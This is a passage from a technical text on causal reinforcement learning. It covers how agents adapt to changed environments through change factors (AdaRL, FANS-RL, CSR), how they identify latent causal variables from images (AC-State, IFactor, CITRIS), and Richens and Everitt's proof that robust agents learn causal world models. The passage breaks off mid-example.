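A false arrow on the list is often harmless in the long run if the environment stays the same. The agent can learn that the extra parent makes no difference, but it needs more data, since one unnecessary binary parent doubles the length of a table. The false arrow also takes up one of the Z parent places, so if a variable has Z true parents, one of them is left out.

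A sparseness limit that is too low causes lasting errors. In the example of the cart with the reversing switch, suppose the correct push earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the wrong push with probability 0.1. If the limit allows only one parent, the model can include the switch or the push, but not both. The agent then cannot learn to match its push to the switch, and earns about 0.5 per attempt instead of 0.9. After 500 attempts it has lost about 200, and more data cannot help because every graph within the limit leaves out one of the two parents. When the designer is unsure, a limit that is too high is therefore safer than one that is too low, although it leads to longer tables and more graphs.

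A softer prior would give each suspected arrow a high probability instead of certainty. An agent with this prior can correct either kind of mistake about an arrow, but removing a wrong arrow can take far more data than adding a missing one. Suppose the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the wrong graph. In the earlier example with x and y, if the prior wrongly leaves the arrow out and y always copies x, eight transitions are enough to overturn it. If the prior wrongly includes the arrow and y equals 1 with probability 0.5 whatever x is, it takes about 2,300 transitions to bring the odds to even.

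Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a general bound on the cost of a wrong prior. They compare posterior sampling with the right prior and with a wrong one over H decisions about a single environment. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected totals differ by at most

2H² · TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the priors, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. For ten decisions and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. For 100 decisions, the same distance gives a bound of 200, which is more than the agent could earn. The bound is informative only if the distance is below 1/(2H). Simchowitz and colleagues also show that, for the worst pairs of priors, no bound can be better by more than a constant factor.

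This result gives a useful guarantee when the probabilities in a prior are slightly off, but not when C-PSRL's list contains a false arrow. If the true prior never includes that arrow and the agent's prior always does, the distance between them is 1, the largest possible value, and the bound is 2H², even though the actual loss may be small. Mutti and colleagues cite this work and leave the effect of a wrong graph on C-PSRL's regret to future research.

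Over a long enough run, the prior usually only needs to give the true environment some probability, a condition known as a "grain of truth". Simchowitz and colleagues consider short runs, such as when a news site can make only a few recommendations before a new reader leaves. For these cases, they suggest estimating the prior from earlier tasks instead of relying on a designer's guess. An agent in a new environment may likewise have only one episode to find out that its prior was wrong.

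## Locating what changed and adapting to it

Suppose an agent has to stop a cart in one step. The cart's next velocity is v′ = v + a − k·v plus noise, so the right push is a = −(1 − k)·v. That is −0.9v on a smooth rail with k = 0.1, and −0.1v on a rough rail with k = 0.9. A policy whose only inputs are position and velocity has to use the same push on both. With the compromise a = −0.5v, the cart still moves at 40% of its original speed, forwards on the smooth rail and backwards on the rough one.

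An agent that can estimate k can adapt to each environment instead of compromising. If it lets a cart with velocity 1 roll freely and the velocity falls to 0.7, then k is about 0.3 and the right push is −0.7v. The agent keeps the law of motion and re-estimates only k. A quantity like k, which describes how one environment differs from the others, is called a change factor.

### Why sparse changes should be quick to learn

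If the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds, a new environment changes few mechanisms, so the agent has few parameters to re-estimate. Take a system with 20 state variables and one action, in which each variable's next value is a linear function of all 21 inputs plus noise with variance σ². The model has 20 · 21 = 420 coefficients. An agent that starts from scratch needs at least 21 transitions from the new environment to determine them. With 50 transitions, each estimated coefficient still adds an average of σ²/50 to the squared prediction error on those transitions, or 8.4σ² in total.

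If only one coefficient has changed and the agent re-estimates only that one, the added error is 0.02σ². Nearly all of the 8.4σ² comes from re-estimating coefficients that were already correct. This reduction depends on choosing the right coefficient, because otherwise the error from the changed mechanism remains however much data the agent collects.

### The graph with change factors

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, built an RL algorithm on this idea. Their model of environment e has three kinds of mechanism:

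- next state: sᵢ′ := fᵢ(parents of sᵢ′, θₑˢ, noise), for each state variable
- observation: o := g(state variables that affect the picture, θₑᵒ, noise)
- reward: r := h(parents of r, θₑʳ, noise)

All environments share the same functions and causal graph and differ only in the change factors θₑ. The graph includes an arrow if it exists in at least one environment, since a change factor can switch it off in the others.

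The policy needs only the reward's ancestors and the change factors that affect the reward directly or through those ancestors. Friction is one of these factors if it affects a velocity that in turn affects the reward. The policy does not need a factor that affects only the image, although the agent still has to estimate that factor to infer the state from the image.

AdaRL has five steps:

1. Collect data in each training environment with a random policy.
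2. Fit one model to all the data, with separate change factors for each environment. The objective favours accurate reconstruction and prediction of pictures and rewards, and penalises arrows and differences between the environments' change factors.
3. Read the compact set off the learnt graph.
4. Train a single policy on all the training environments, with the compact state variables and change factors as its inputs.
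5. In the new environment, record a few samples, estimate its change factors with everything else fixed, and apply the policy without further training.

If the agent observes the state directly, the data determine the graph under the usual faithfulness assumption. This guarantee does not cover states that the agent must infer from images. AdaRL, by Huang and colleagues, treats the environment's label as one more variable. A mechanism has changed if its output still depends on the label after conditioning on the output's parents. ICP uses the same kind of dependence to reject a set of predictors, whereas AdaRL uses it to locate the change.

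The AdaRL paper also bounds the error in the estimated value of states in new environments. One term of the bound shrinks only as the number of training environments grows. With five environments and 95% confidence, that term is at least 0.81 on a scale where the largest possible error is 1, so the evidence for AdaRL has to come from experiments.

### Scores with few samples

In the CartPole tests, the training environments had gravity of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40, or a cart mass between 0.5 and 4.5. The new environments had values either inside the training range (gravity 15, mass 1) or outside it (gravity 55, mass 5.5). The table gives average scores over 30 random seeds when the agent observed the true state and had 50 samples from the new environment. The oracle trained entirely in the new environment, and the pooled policy had no change factors. PEARL and CAVIA are meta-learning methods.

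| New environment | Oracle | Pooled policy | CAVIA | PEARL | AdaRL without graph | AdaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity inside range | 2,486 | 1,099 | 1,603 | 1,647 | 1,941 | 2,218 |
| Gravity outside range | 694 | 205 | 392 | 435 | 440 | 508 |
| Mass inside range | 2,678 | 749 | 2,140 | 1,784 | 1,946 | 2,260 |
| Mass outside range | 1,406 | 371 | 973 | 794 | 875 | 1,002 |
| Both inside range | 1,984 | 365 | 1,013 | 1,261 | 1,157 | 1,428 |
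| Both outside range | 939 | 337 | 648 | 544 | 596 | 689 |

AdaRL reached 71–89% of the oracle's score, and the pooled policy reached 18–44%. Scores varied widely between seeds. For gravity inside the range, AdaRL's standard deviation was 982, and its lead over both meta-learning methods was not statistically significant. When the agent worked from images, the estimated factor was still roughly linear in gravity and monotonic in mass. Fifty samples gave nearly the same estimates as 10,000.

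Huang and colleagues trained agents to play Pong on upright and upside-down images, then tested them on images rotated by 90° and 270°. With 50 samples, AdaRL scored 19.0 at 90° and 15.8 at 270°, compared with 15.8 and 10.8 for the best competing methods and about 6 for the pooled policy. With 20 samples, AdaRL's scores fell to 16.8 and 12.7.

AdaRL's advantage was smallest when the reward changed. In one group of Pong tests, the reward was proportional to how far from the paddle's centre the ball hit, and only the constant of proportionality differed between environments. With 50 samples and a constant outside the training range, AdaRL scored 6.1 and the best competitor 6.2. This is a poor test of adaptation, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. It is also a counterexample to Huang and colleagues' claim that the compact set is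 minimal. The constant is in the set because it has an arrow to the reward, but the best policy does not depend on it.

### Inferring the environment without a graph

Meta-learning trains on many tasks so that a new one needs little data. MAML learns initial network weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. CAVIA updates only a small set of context parameters, and PEARL infers a context vector from recent experience. Like AdaRL, both describe an environment by a few numbers, but AdaRL's graph also specifies which mechanism each number can affect.

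The version of AdaRL without a graph isolates this difference. It scored below the better of CAVIA and PEARL in four of the six environments in the table. Across all six, adding the graph raised the score by an average of 23% with 20 samples, 17% with 50 and 14% with 10,000. The full method beat the better meta-learner by an average of 14%, 13% and 7% at those sample sizes. Both sets of figures are consistent with the argument from sparse change, which predicts the largest benefit when data are scarcest.

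The comparison may put the meta-learners at a disadvantage, since five values of gravity give them few tasks to learn from. AdaRL led the better of MAML and CAVIA by about 6% on two simulated robots with different target speeds, with 20 training tasks and 50,000 samples from the new task.

When only the task changes, an agent can also reuse its whole dynamics model. In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that agents with a graph-structured model generally learnt new control tasks better from transferred knowledge than from scratch, even though their actions took effect after random delays. This comparison does not show whether the graph itself helped, because any earlier training might have given the same benefit.

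### Factors that change over time

AdaRL assumes that the change factors stay constant within an environment, but some, such as wind and wear, do not. *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) also models how the factors change, with each factor's next value depending on the current values of some of the factors plus noise. Its method, FANS-RL, uses a recurrent network to infer the current factors from the history of states, actions and rewards, and gives the policy those that can affect the reward. It can follow gradual changes within and between episodes. For sudden changes, it updates the factors only at fixed steps, which someone has to specify.

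Even if nobody observes the factors, the data determine the arrows among states, actions and reward, and which state variables the factors affect, but not how many factors there are or how they influence one another. The proof requires that the agent observes the state and that there are no hidden confounders.

Feng and colleagues tested FANS-RL on simulated robots with changing wind, gravity, mass or goals. It achieved higher returns than the meta-learning methods VariBAD and TRIO, and than LILAC and ZeUS, which summarise all changes in one shared vector. Its lead grew when the environment changed faster or when several factors changed together. Removing the separate factors reduced performance more than removing any other component. In a task where a robot arm inserts a peg at a moving target, FANS-RL's best average return when learning from images was 18.0, against 12.5 for ZeUS. Only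 the goal moved, so the task does not test whether the method can tell one changed mechanism from another.

Learning the graph takes a lot of computation, which Feng and colleagues say makes the method harder to apply to larger problems. The graph is also fixed after the first stage of learning, so a change factor can switch off an existing arrow but cannot add a new one.

### When new variables appear

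A harder level of a game may contain an enemy that the agent has never met, and no setting of the old factors can describe it. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, propose a method, CSR, that first decides whether this has happened:

1. Re-estimate only the change factors, and measure how well the model predicts the next picture.
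2. If the error is above a threshold, add new state variables and train the new parts of the model. The threshold is the model's final error on the first task.
3. Remove variables that have no remaining use in the current task, but keep them available for later ones.

CSR can choose how many variables to add by trying different expansions and comparing their prediction errors. This worked better than adding a random or fixed number, but Yang and colleagues found it very time-consuming.

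CSR was tested on four CartPole tasks in sequence, with images as input. The table shows average scores over five runs. An episode ends after 500 steps, so 500 is the highest possible score. Dreamer plans with a learnt world model that has no causal graph.

| Task | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | Steps CSR needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 2. New gravity and cart mass | 398 | 468 | 500 | 2,000 |
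| 3. Friction that varies | 312 | 410 | 500 | 4,000 |
| 4. Additional forces to choose from | 356 | 408 | 500 | 10,000 |

AdaRL handles the kind of change made in task 2, and it came close there. The gap widened in task 3, which introduced a new variable, friction, shown by coloured segments of the track. The colours matter because Yang and colleagues' proof that the data identify a new variable assumes that its value is a function of the current picture and reward. A track that looked the same everywhere would violate that assumption.

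CSR also learnt faster than its competitors when it moved from easy to hard levels of CoinRun, a platform game whose harder levels add enemies. It had the highest average score in each of five Atari games with changing modes and difficulties. In Alien it scored 1,587 ± 127, against 1,148 ± 126 for AdaRL. Its lead in the other four games was smaller relative to the variation between runs. In Bank Heist, for example, it scored 1,454 ± 179, against 1,314 ± 342 for Dreamer.

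The threshold is a weak point. An enemy that covers 25 pixels of a 64 × 64 picture makes up 0.6% of it, so a model that leaves it out may still predict the picture well enough to pass. A busier background in a new level could also push the prediction error over the threshold, even if the level contains nothing new that matters to the agent.

### A controlled test of causal structure

These algorithms differ from their competitors in many ways, but Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of structure in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, using a prediction task without rewards or actions. They generated data from random causal graphs with 10 or 20 variables and trained a small network to predict each variable from others. All the models had the same architecture but different inputs. The causal models used only a variable's parents, from either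 the true graph or a learnt one. Other structured models used its children, or both parents and children. The monolithic models used every other variable, and one of them was trained with MAML to adapt quickly. In each test, the researchers set one variable by an intervention that had not occurred in training.

With little training data, the structured models had lower average error than the monolithic ones, especially on large and sparse graphs. The model that used both a variable's parents and its children as inputs had the best average score, ahead of the causal models. Non-causal models were also better at predicting the variable that the intervention had set and variables without parents. In both cases a causal model has no useful inputs, while the variable's children still carry information about it.

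The causal models' advantage was in predicting the parents of the changed variable. A model that predicts a variable from its effects can fail badly when an intervention changes one of those effects, as with the reversed velocity sensor. An average over 20 variables largely hides such failures, because an intervention on one variable can cause them only in the predictions of its few parents.

Scherrer and colleagues then trained the models further on a few samples from the changed system. The structured models adapted considerably faster than the monolithic ones, which overfitted small samples even after a single update. The causal models adapted only slightly faster than the other structured models. Most of the gain in speed therefore came from having few inputs rather than from having the causes as inputs.

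In the causal models, most of the updating occurred in the network for the changed variable. Updating only that network helped further when there were few samples. A softer rule, which made larger updates to networks that fitted the new data worse, also helped and did not require knowing which variable had changed. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) also aims to discover a modular world model from interventions.

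The test suits causal models in that every intervention changes exactly one mechanism, but it understates a risk in RL. A dynamics model predicts forwards in time, so it seldom predicts causes from their effects, whereas an agent that infers its state from sensors or images does so constantly.

### Changes that the data cannot separate

Even two change factors can be impossible to estimate from data collected under one policy. Let m be the strength of the cart's motor, so that v′ = v + m·a − k·v, and suppose the agent always pushes with a = −0.5v. A cart with m = 1 and k = 0.2 then keeps 30% of its velocity at each step, and so does a cart with m = 0.6 and k = 0.4. The agent cannot tell them apart, however much data it collects with this policy. But stopping the first cart in one step takes a push of −0.8v, while stopping the second takes −v. If the agent has the first cart but assumes the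 second cart's values, its push sends the cart backwards at 20% of its original speed.

A few pushes of a different size would show which pair is correct. Having the right variation among samples from a new environment therefore matters more than having many of them. AdaRL uses a single estimate of the change factors, whereas posterior sampling would keep both pairs as candidates until the data ruled one out.

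With images, the location of a change can depend on how the model defines the state. In Pong, rotating the image changes only the observation mechanism if the state is the paddle's position on the court, but it changes the dynamics if the state is the paddle's position on the screen. The policy needs to know the angle only in the second case. Huang and colleagues chose the second definition, though both fit the same images. They describe each estimated factor as a monotonic function of the quantity that changed, yet with 10,000 samples one of the two factors for rotation was 1.69 at 180° and 0.44 at 270°. Yang and colleagues prove that the data identify the factors for the dynamics only when the transitions are linear.

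When many mechanisms change at once, the advantage of re-estimating only a few numbers disappears. If 300 of the 420 coefficients in the linear example differ, the agent has to relearn most of the model, and if it can adjust only a few factors, most of the changes stay uncorrected. Training also becomes harder because the policy has to work for combinations of factor values. Five values each of gravity, mass and friction make 125 environments, and an agent trained in only a few of them may estimate all three factors correctly and still choose poor actions.

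## Learning the causal variables from raw observations

A causal graph needs variables, and in most methods so far a designer or simulator supplies them. An agent that sees only camera pixels has to work out which features of the image are the variables. Mistakes at this step hurt performance. AC-LSCM, for example, lost its advantage over its competitors when it had to learn its own variables.

### Two factors and their rotation

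Suppose each picture shows a cart at position z₁ and a lamp of brightness z₂. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ are the same two factors rotated by 45° (with one axis flipped). They are also independent and normal with variance 1, and the position and brightness can be calculated from them. A model that samples u₁ and u₂, converts them to z₁ and z₂ and then generates the picture therefore produces exactly the same distribution of pictures as the true process, so no number of passively collected pictures can show which pair is the real one.

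Interventions do distinguish them. If z₁ and z₂ are both 1, then u₁ = √2 and u₂ = 0. Setting u₁ to 0 while holding u₂ fixed moves the cart from 1 to 0 and dims the lamp from 1 to 0. An agent that plans with the rotated factors treats this as a change to one variable, but it takes two separate interventions in the world.

Latent factors are identifiable if every model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions recovers the same factors, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. Independent continuous factors can be unidentifiable even when they aren't normally distributed. A flexible network can convert them to standard normal factors, rotate them and convert them back, which mixes the factors without changing their joint distribution.

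This difficulty adds to the one in the storks and births example, where the variables were known but passive data did not determine the graph.

### What narrows the choice

Several kinds of extra information count against the rotated pair:

- **Actions.** A push that moves the cart by 1 leaves the lamp alone, but it changes both u₁ and u₂ by 0.71.
- **Time order.** Suppose the cart's position carries over to the next step with a coefficient of 0.9, and the lamp's brightness with 0.5. Then the next u₁ is 0.7u₁ + 0.2u₂ plus noise, so the rotated factors need arrows between them and the true ones do not. If both coefficients were 0.7, time order would not help.
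- **Several environments.** In a second room, the variance of the cart's position is 4. Both rotated factors then have variance 2.5, and they become correlated, whereas only one of the true mechanisms has changed.
- **Known intervention targets.** A label on each step records whether somebody intervened on the cart or on the lamp.

In the first three cases, the rotated model can still fit the data if it has enough arrows. We reject it because, under the sparsity assumption, we prefer models with few arrows or few changing mechanisms. This preference can lead us to choose the wrong model, as it did with the red and blue rooms.

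### Separating the agent from the background

Many tasks do not require every factor. It may be enough to separate what the agent can influence from everything else.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, give the example of an agent walking past a pond. Its position depends on its actions, while the ducks, ripples and sunlight do not. They model this as an exogenous block MDP, a block MDP whose hidden state has two parts, s and ξ, with

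P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ).

The background ξ can be arbitrarily complex and predictable from its past, but it must not affect s or be affected by the agent's actions. These actions make it possible to distinguish s from ξ, so the data can come from a single environment and need no rewards.

One way to use the actions is to train an inverse model, which predicts the action taken between two successive pictures. If the agent did not choose its actions by watching the ducks, representing them does not improve this prediction, so the model can leave them out. However, it may also discard part of the agent's own state. For example, suppose the agent is on a circular track with nine positions, and each action moves it one place clockwise or anticlockwise. An encoder could give positions 1, 4 and 7 one code, positions 2, 5 and 8 another, and positions 3, 6 and 9 a third. The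 model could then predict every action perfectly, even though each code leaves three possible positions for the agent.

A multi-step inverse model predicts the first of several actions. If the agent starts at position 1 and is at position 4 after three steps, its first action must have been clockwise, and if it is at position 7, anticlockwise. An encoder that merges 4 and 7 loses the information needed to predict that action, so training forces it to separate them.

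Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, PPE, predicts the whole sequence of actions that led to a picture:

1. Extend every sequence kept so far by each possible action.
2. Carry out these sequences many times and record the picture at the end.
3. Train a classifier to guess the sequence from the picture.
4. If the classifier nearly always gives two sequences the same probability, conclude that they lead to the same state and drop one.

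The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to S²A²H, up to logarithmic factors, for S controllable states, A actions and H steps, and does not depend directly on the number of background states. This result requires every episode to start in nearly the same controllable state and the controllable part to be almost deterministic. With 100 states and 20 steps, the transition probabilities may deviate from deterministic ones by a total of at most 1/8,000.

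Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on "combination locks" of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps with random background noise. The agent has ten actions at each step, and a single wrong one rules out any reward. PPE solved all four locks. PPO with an exploration bonus solved only the two shortest, while one-step inverse models and a bisimulation method solved none within 500,000 episodes. Bisimulation fails because it treats all states that have never produced a reward as equivalent, so it merges them and gives the agent no guidance on where to explore.

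### AC-State

PPE needs to restart the agent again and again, which is impractical for most robots. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, removed this requirement. Their method, AC-State, learns an encoder f from one long recording by minimising

−log P(aₜ | f(xₜ), f(xₜ₊ₖ); k),

where xₜ is the picture at step t, aₜ is the action taken then, and k is drawn at random between 1 and a maximum K. An encoder that copied the whole picture would also do well at this task, so AC-State looks for the one with the fewest distinct codes among those that predict best. In practice, it approximates this by penalising the information in the code and forcing the code to be one of a finite list.

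The theorem shows that, with unlimited data, no grouping of pictures coarser than the true controllable states can predict the actions equally well. The method therefore recovers the controllable state up to a relabelling. The proof assumes finitely many controllable states, deterministic transitions between them, and a route of at most D steps from any state to any other. The data-collection policy must ignore the background and try every action in every state. Lamb and colleagues note that these requirements exclude continuous control and irreversible damage, and make the method infeasible for an arm with many joints.

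In a test of AC-State, a real robot arm moved between nine positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights and toy drinking birds. From 14,000 pictures taken over six hours, AC-State learnt codes that matched the nine positions exactly. A one-step inverse model merged the centre position with those to its left and right, as the theory predicts. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures, merged positions that looked alike.

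In another test, each image showed nine mazes with an agent in each, and AC-State received the actions of only one agent. The other eight looked and behaved the same, so only the actions could identify the right one. AC-State recovered that agent's position almost perfectly from 3,000 samples. When a third of the available actions sent the agent back to the start, random exploration reached at most a quarter of the maze, while planning with the learnt states reached all of it within 25,000 samples.

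These tests used the same kind of background throughout. The theorem covers images that the training data could contain, and does not guarantee that a neural encoder will ignore a kind of background it has never seen. AC-State also outputs a single label for the whole controllable state without dividing it into the variables that a causal graph would need.

### Gaps in the guarantee

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two errors in the theory. One is the claim by Lamb and colleagues that looking D steps ahead is enough, when D steps can be too few. Suppose an agent at a junction can take a long loop, which passes b and then c, or a short loop, which passes only d. Its choices matter only at the junction, and no two places are more than three steps apart. One, two or three steps after the junction, telling c from d never helps to identify which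 loop the agent took first, so AC-State with K = 3 need not learn to separate them. After four steps it does help, because an agent at d took the long loop first and an agent at c took the short one.

Levine and colleagues prove that if any number of steps is enough, then 2D² + D steps are enough, which is 21 steps for D = 3. In the worst case, the required number grows with the square of D.

The other error occurs in periodic systems, where the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps. Two states may then never be reachable from the same start in the same number of steps, so AC-State can merge them whatever the value of K. ACDF fixes this by adding a forward model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. If merging two states makes the next code unpredictable, the forward model's error reveals the mistake. Because the model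 predicts codes rather than pictures, it still doesn't need to represent the background.

On images of a periodic maze-like world, ACDF learnt an encoder good enough for planning in 19 of 20 runs, while AC-State did so in only one of 20. Both succeeded in every run on the original nine mazes. Levine and colleagues call the failures edge cases, because K = D is sufficient if there is even one state where the agent can stay put. Mazes usually have many such states, since an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is.

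These theorems do not cover newer systems. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses a one-step inverse model with continuous states and actions and no limit on the number of codes, and acknowledges that existing guarantees do not cover this combination. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns to separate controllable from uncontrollable features in video without rewards, then plans towards a goal image. This split suits irrelevant background pixels, but the paper concedes that the split could not capture something that interferes directly with the task, such as an object blocking the view.

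### Adding relevance to reward

Whether an agent can control a variable is, on its own, a poor test of whether that variable matters for a task. Selecting variables this way can leave out the traffic light, as CDL does, and keeps the radio station, which a driver can change without affecting the journey.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, therefore sort information along two axes. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight:

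| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | The curtain | A bird that the movement scares away |
| Uncontrollable | The weather | A distant plane |

They argue that the best action depends only on the curtain, since opening it is right in any weather. Their model has three groups of latent variables. Group x follows its own dynamics under the agent's actions, group y evolves independently of both x and the actions, and group z may depend on everything, but it influences only itself. The reward is the sum rₓ + r_y, so the return also splits into a part from x and a part from y. The part from y is the same under every policy, so an agent that ignores y loses nothing.

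Many divisions into x, y and z fit the same data. In the extreme case, x contains everything and the other groups are empty. Wang and colleagues therefore choose the model in which x carries the least information about the observations. Training penalises information stored in x more than information stored in y or z, which pushes as much as possible out of x. The two-factor example shows why some rule for choosing among the models that fit is needed, but there is no accompanying proof that this rule selects the true groups.

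Wang and colleagues report that their model controlled simulated robots better than earlier methods did, under several kinds of distraction. The comparison with Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), which separates features only by whether they are relevant to reward, shows where the extra structure helps. When the camera shook, TIA's task features still included the camera's movement. Wang and colleagues found that their model put the robot's position in x and the movement of the camera and background elsewhere.

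*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) disputes the claim that an agent needs only what is both controllable and relevant to reward, since a driver also has to watch other cars and the weather. The objection is right about driving, but it applies more to the label "controllable" than to Wang and colleagues' rule for dropping variables. Their rule allows the agent to drop an uncontrollable factor only if it adds to the reward separately and does not influence x. A red light fails this condition because the penalty depends jointly on the light and the car's position. A model that fits the data properly therefore has to put the light in x, although the agent cannot control it.

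### Recovering blocks and single factors

Liu and colleagues' own model, IFactor, keeps all four groups separate. The two groups that matter to reward depend on their own and each other's past, but not on the irrelevant groups. The two irrelevant groups may depend on the past of all four. In each pair, the controllable group also depends on the action. The policy uses both relevant groups.

They prove that each group is identifiable as a block, meaning that a one-to-one function connects the learnt group to the true one. The main assumption is that the latent factors and the remaining noise in the reward can be worked out from the image and the total future reward. The factors' effect on these quantities must also vary enough from state to state, which rules out a purely linear relation.

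Block recovery rules out rotations that mix variables from different blocks, but permits those within a block. If the cart's position matters to the reward and the lamp doesn't, IFactor cannot mix the two. But position and velocity are in the same block, and the learnt block may contain any invertible mixture of them. Liu and colleagues consider block recovery sufficient for control because a policy network can undo the mixture. It is not sufficient for recovering a sparse graph inside the block, or for re-estimating only the mechanism that changed. They report that IFactor accurately identified the true latent variables in simulations with known factors, and outperformed earlier methods on versions of two robot benchmarks.

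Separating individual factors takes more information. *CITRIS*, by Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), learns from image sequences with labels for which variables were intervened on at each step, but not necessarily their new values. In the cart and lamp example, the factor assigned to the lamp should depend on the lamp's label but not on the cart's, and the rotated factors fail this requirement. If the cart and lamp were always intervened on together, their labels would be identical and could not be used to separate them.

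A causal variable in CITRIS may have several dimensions, such as a lamp's brightness and colour. The method recovers only the part that the interventions affect, up to an invertible transformation. If the interventions change only the brightness, CITRIS cannot identify the colour as belonging to the lamp. On sequences of rendered 3D images, CITRIS recovered the underlying variables better than earlier methods.

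Robot data rarely include such labels. *BISCUIT* (2023), a later method by Lippe and colleagues, uses the robot's action but doesn't need a list of the variables it affects. It assumes that each variable has two mechanisms, one for when the robot interacts with it and one for when it does not, and learns an on-off switch that selects between them. If every variable has its own pattern of interactions and the two mechanisms differ enough, BISCUIT identifies each variable up to order and an invertible rescaling. Lippe and colleagues report accurate recovery on three data sets modelled on robotics, including a realistic simulated household.

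This is close to the input a causal dynamics model needs, but the assumption is strong. If the robot always moves two objects together, they have the same pattern of interactions, so the method cannot tell them apart.

### Does structure help when the input is an image?

*Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark for this question. Existing environments had fixed and complicated causal graphs, which made it hard to tell why a method failed. In the benchmark's environments, researchers can set the number of variables, the density of the graph and the length of its causal chains. One environment has blocks that push each other, and the other is a chemical environment like those used to test CDL and DSAP.

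Ke and colleagues studied agents that see images. They compared models that compress the whole scene into one vector with object-centred models, which give each object its own part of the state. They judged the models by their predictions and by the reward an agent earned when planning with them, and found that building in structure and modularity can help. This is stronger evidence for representing objects separately than for learnt causal graphs, because a model can predict well without recovering the true causal arrows, and one object may involve several causal variables, since its weight, position and colour may all have different causes.

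### World models of 2026

The word "causal" in the name of a video world model often means only that the network predicts each frame from earlier frames and not from later ones. A model restricted in this way can still learn any number of spurious relations.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal" in a sense closer to cause and effect. It starts from Dreamer 4, whose tokenizer compresses each frame without any information about actions or rewards. The method keeps the tokenizer unchanged and re-encodes its output into the same four groups that IFactor uses. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and the model predicts the reward from the two reward-relevant groups. On tasks without distractions, the normalised score rose by 14%, to 0.199. More importantly for generalisation, a changed background mostly affected the groups that are not reward-relevant.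 The design separates the effects of actions from other changes but, like IFactor, does not try to isolate individual variables.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) also uses "causal" to mean cause and effect, but it starts from recorded states, actions and rewards rather than pixels. Several agents act together, and their hidden intentions confound the data. To break the link between intentions and actions, each agent takes a random action with probability σ instead of the expert's choice. The method then tests for dependence between variables at successive steps and uses the resulting graph to mask the dynamics model's inputs.

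More randomness produced better graphs and better predictions. But across 1,240 trained models, Ghosh found no association between graph quality and prediction quality when comparing models with the same σ, and a model without a graph predicted as well as the masked one when trained on the same data. The mask did help when agents saw only part of the state and when the layout was new, but a corrupted mask was worse than none. In the ordinary tests, then, the benefit came from the varied actions in the data. The multi-step inverse models also depend on varied actions, because their guarantees require data covering every action in every controllable state.

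## Whether a robust agent must hold a causal model

In several of the comparisons so far, a network without a causal graph did about as well as one with a graph. The network without a graph may still have learnt the causal structure of its environment. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learnt this structure if it performs well under a large enough set of environment shifts.

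Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, proves only that some optimal controller chooses its actions as a fixed function of the system's state. Researchers often cite it for the much stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but a controller that always does the same thing can fit the theorem's description without modelling anything.

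### Low regret under every shift

Richens and Everitt study a single decision. The agent observes some of the environment's variables, chooses an action and receives a utility U, which depends on the action and on some of the variables. Its regret is

δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy],

where the best policy has the same observations as the agent. If the best policy earns 0.80 on average after a shift and the agent earns 0.75, the regret under that shift is 0.05.

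The shifts are local interventions, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. Examples are setting a variable to a fixed value, adding a constant to it, or flipping a binary variable. The class also includes shifts that hide some of the agent's observations, and mixtures, which pick one of several interventions at random with given probabilities. Describing these shifts does not require knowing the causal graph. Describing other soft interventions can require it, because making Y depend on X would create a cycle if Y were a cause of X.

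Suppose we know the variables, the utility function and the agent's policy under every shift in this class. If the policies are optimal, then in almost all environments we can recover the causal graph over the utility's ancestors and all the probabilities in it. If the regret never exceeds δ, we can recover an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Its graph contains no false arrows but may lack arrows for weak effects.

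"Almost all" excludes coincidences. For example, a variable that changes the spread of another variable but not its mean might never affect which action is best.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An agent with the exact causal model can compute the best policy under any of these shifts, and an agent with a slightly wrong model can keep its regret roughly proportional to the model's error. The same model works for other utility functions over the same variables.

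### Reading a probability from a change of action

The proof shows how to infer the causal model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent fits a cart with smooth or rough wheels each morning. It earns a reward of 1 for smooth wheels on a dry rail or rough wheels on a wet one, and 0 otherwise. Rain falls on 30% of nights. The rail is wet with probability 0.9 after a rainy night and 0.2 after a dry one. The agent knows these probabilities but observes neither the rain nor the rail.

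An experimenter who knows only the utility function can find the probability of a wet rail without rain as follows:

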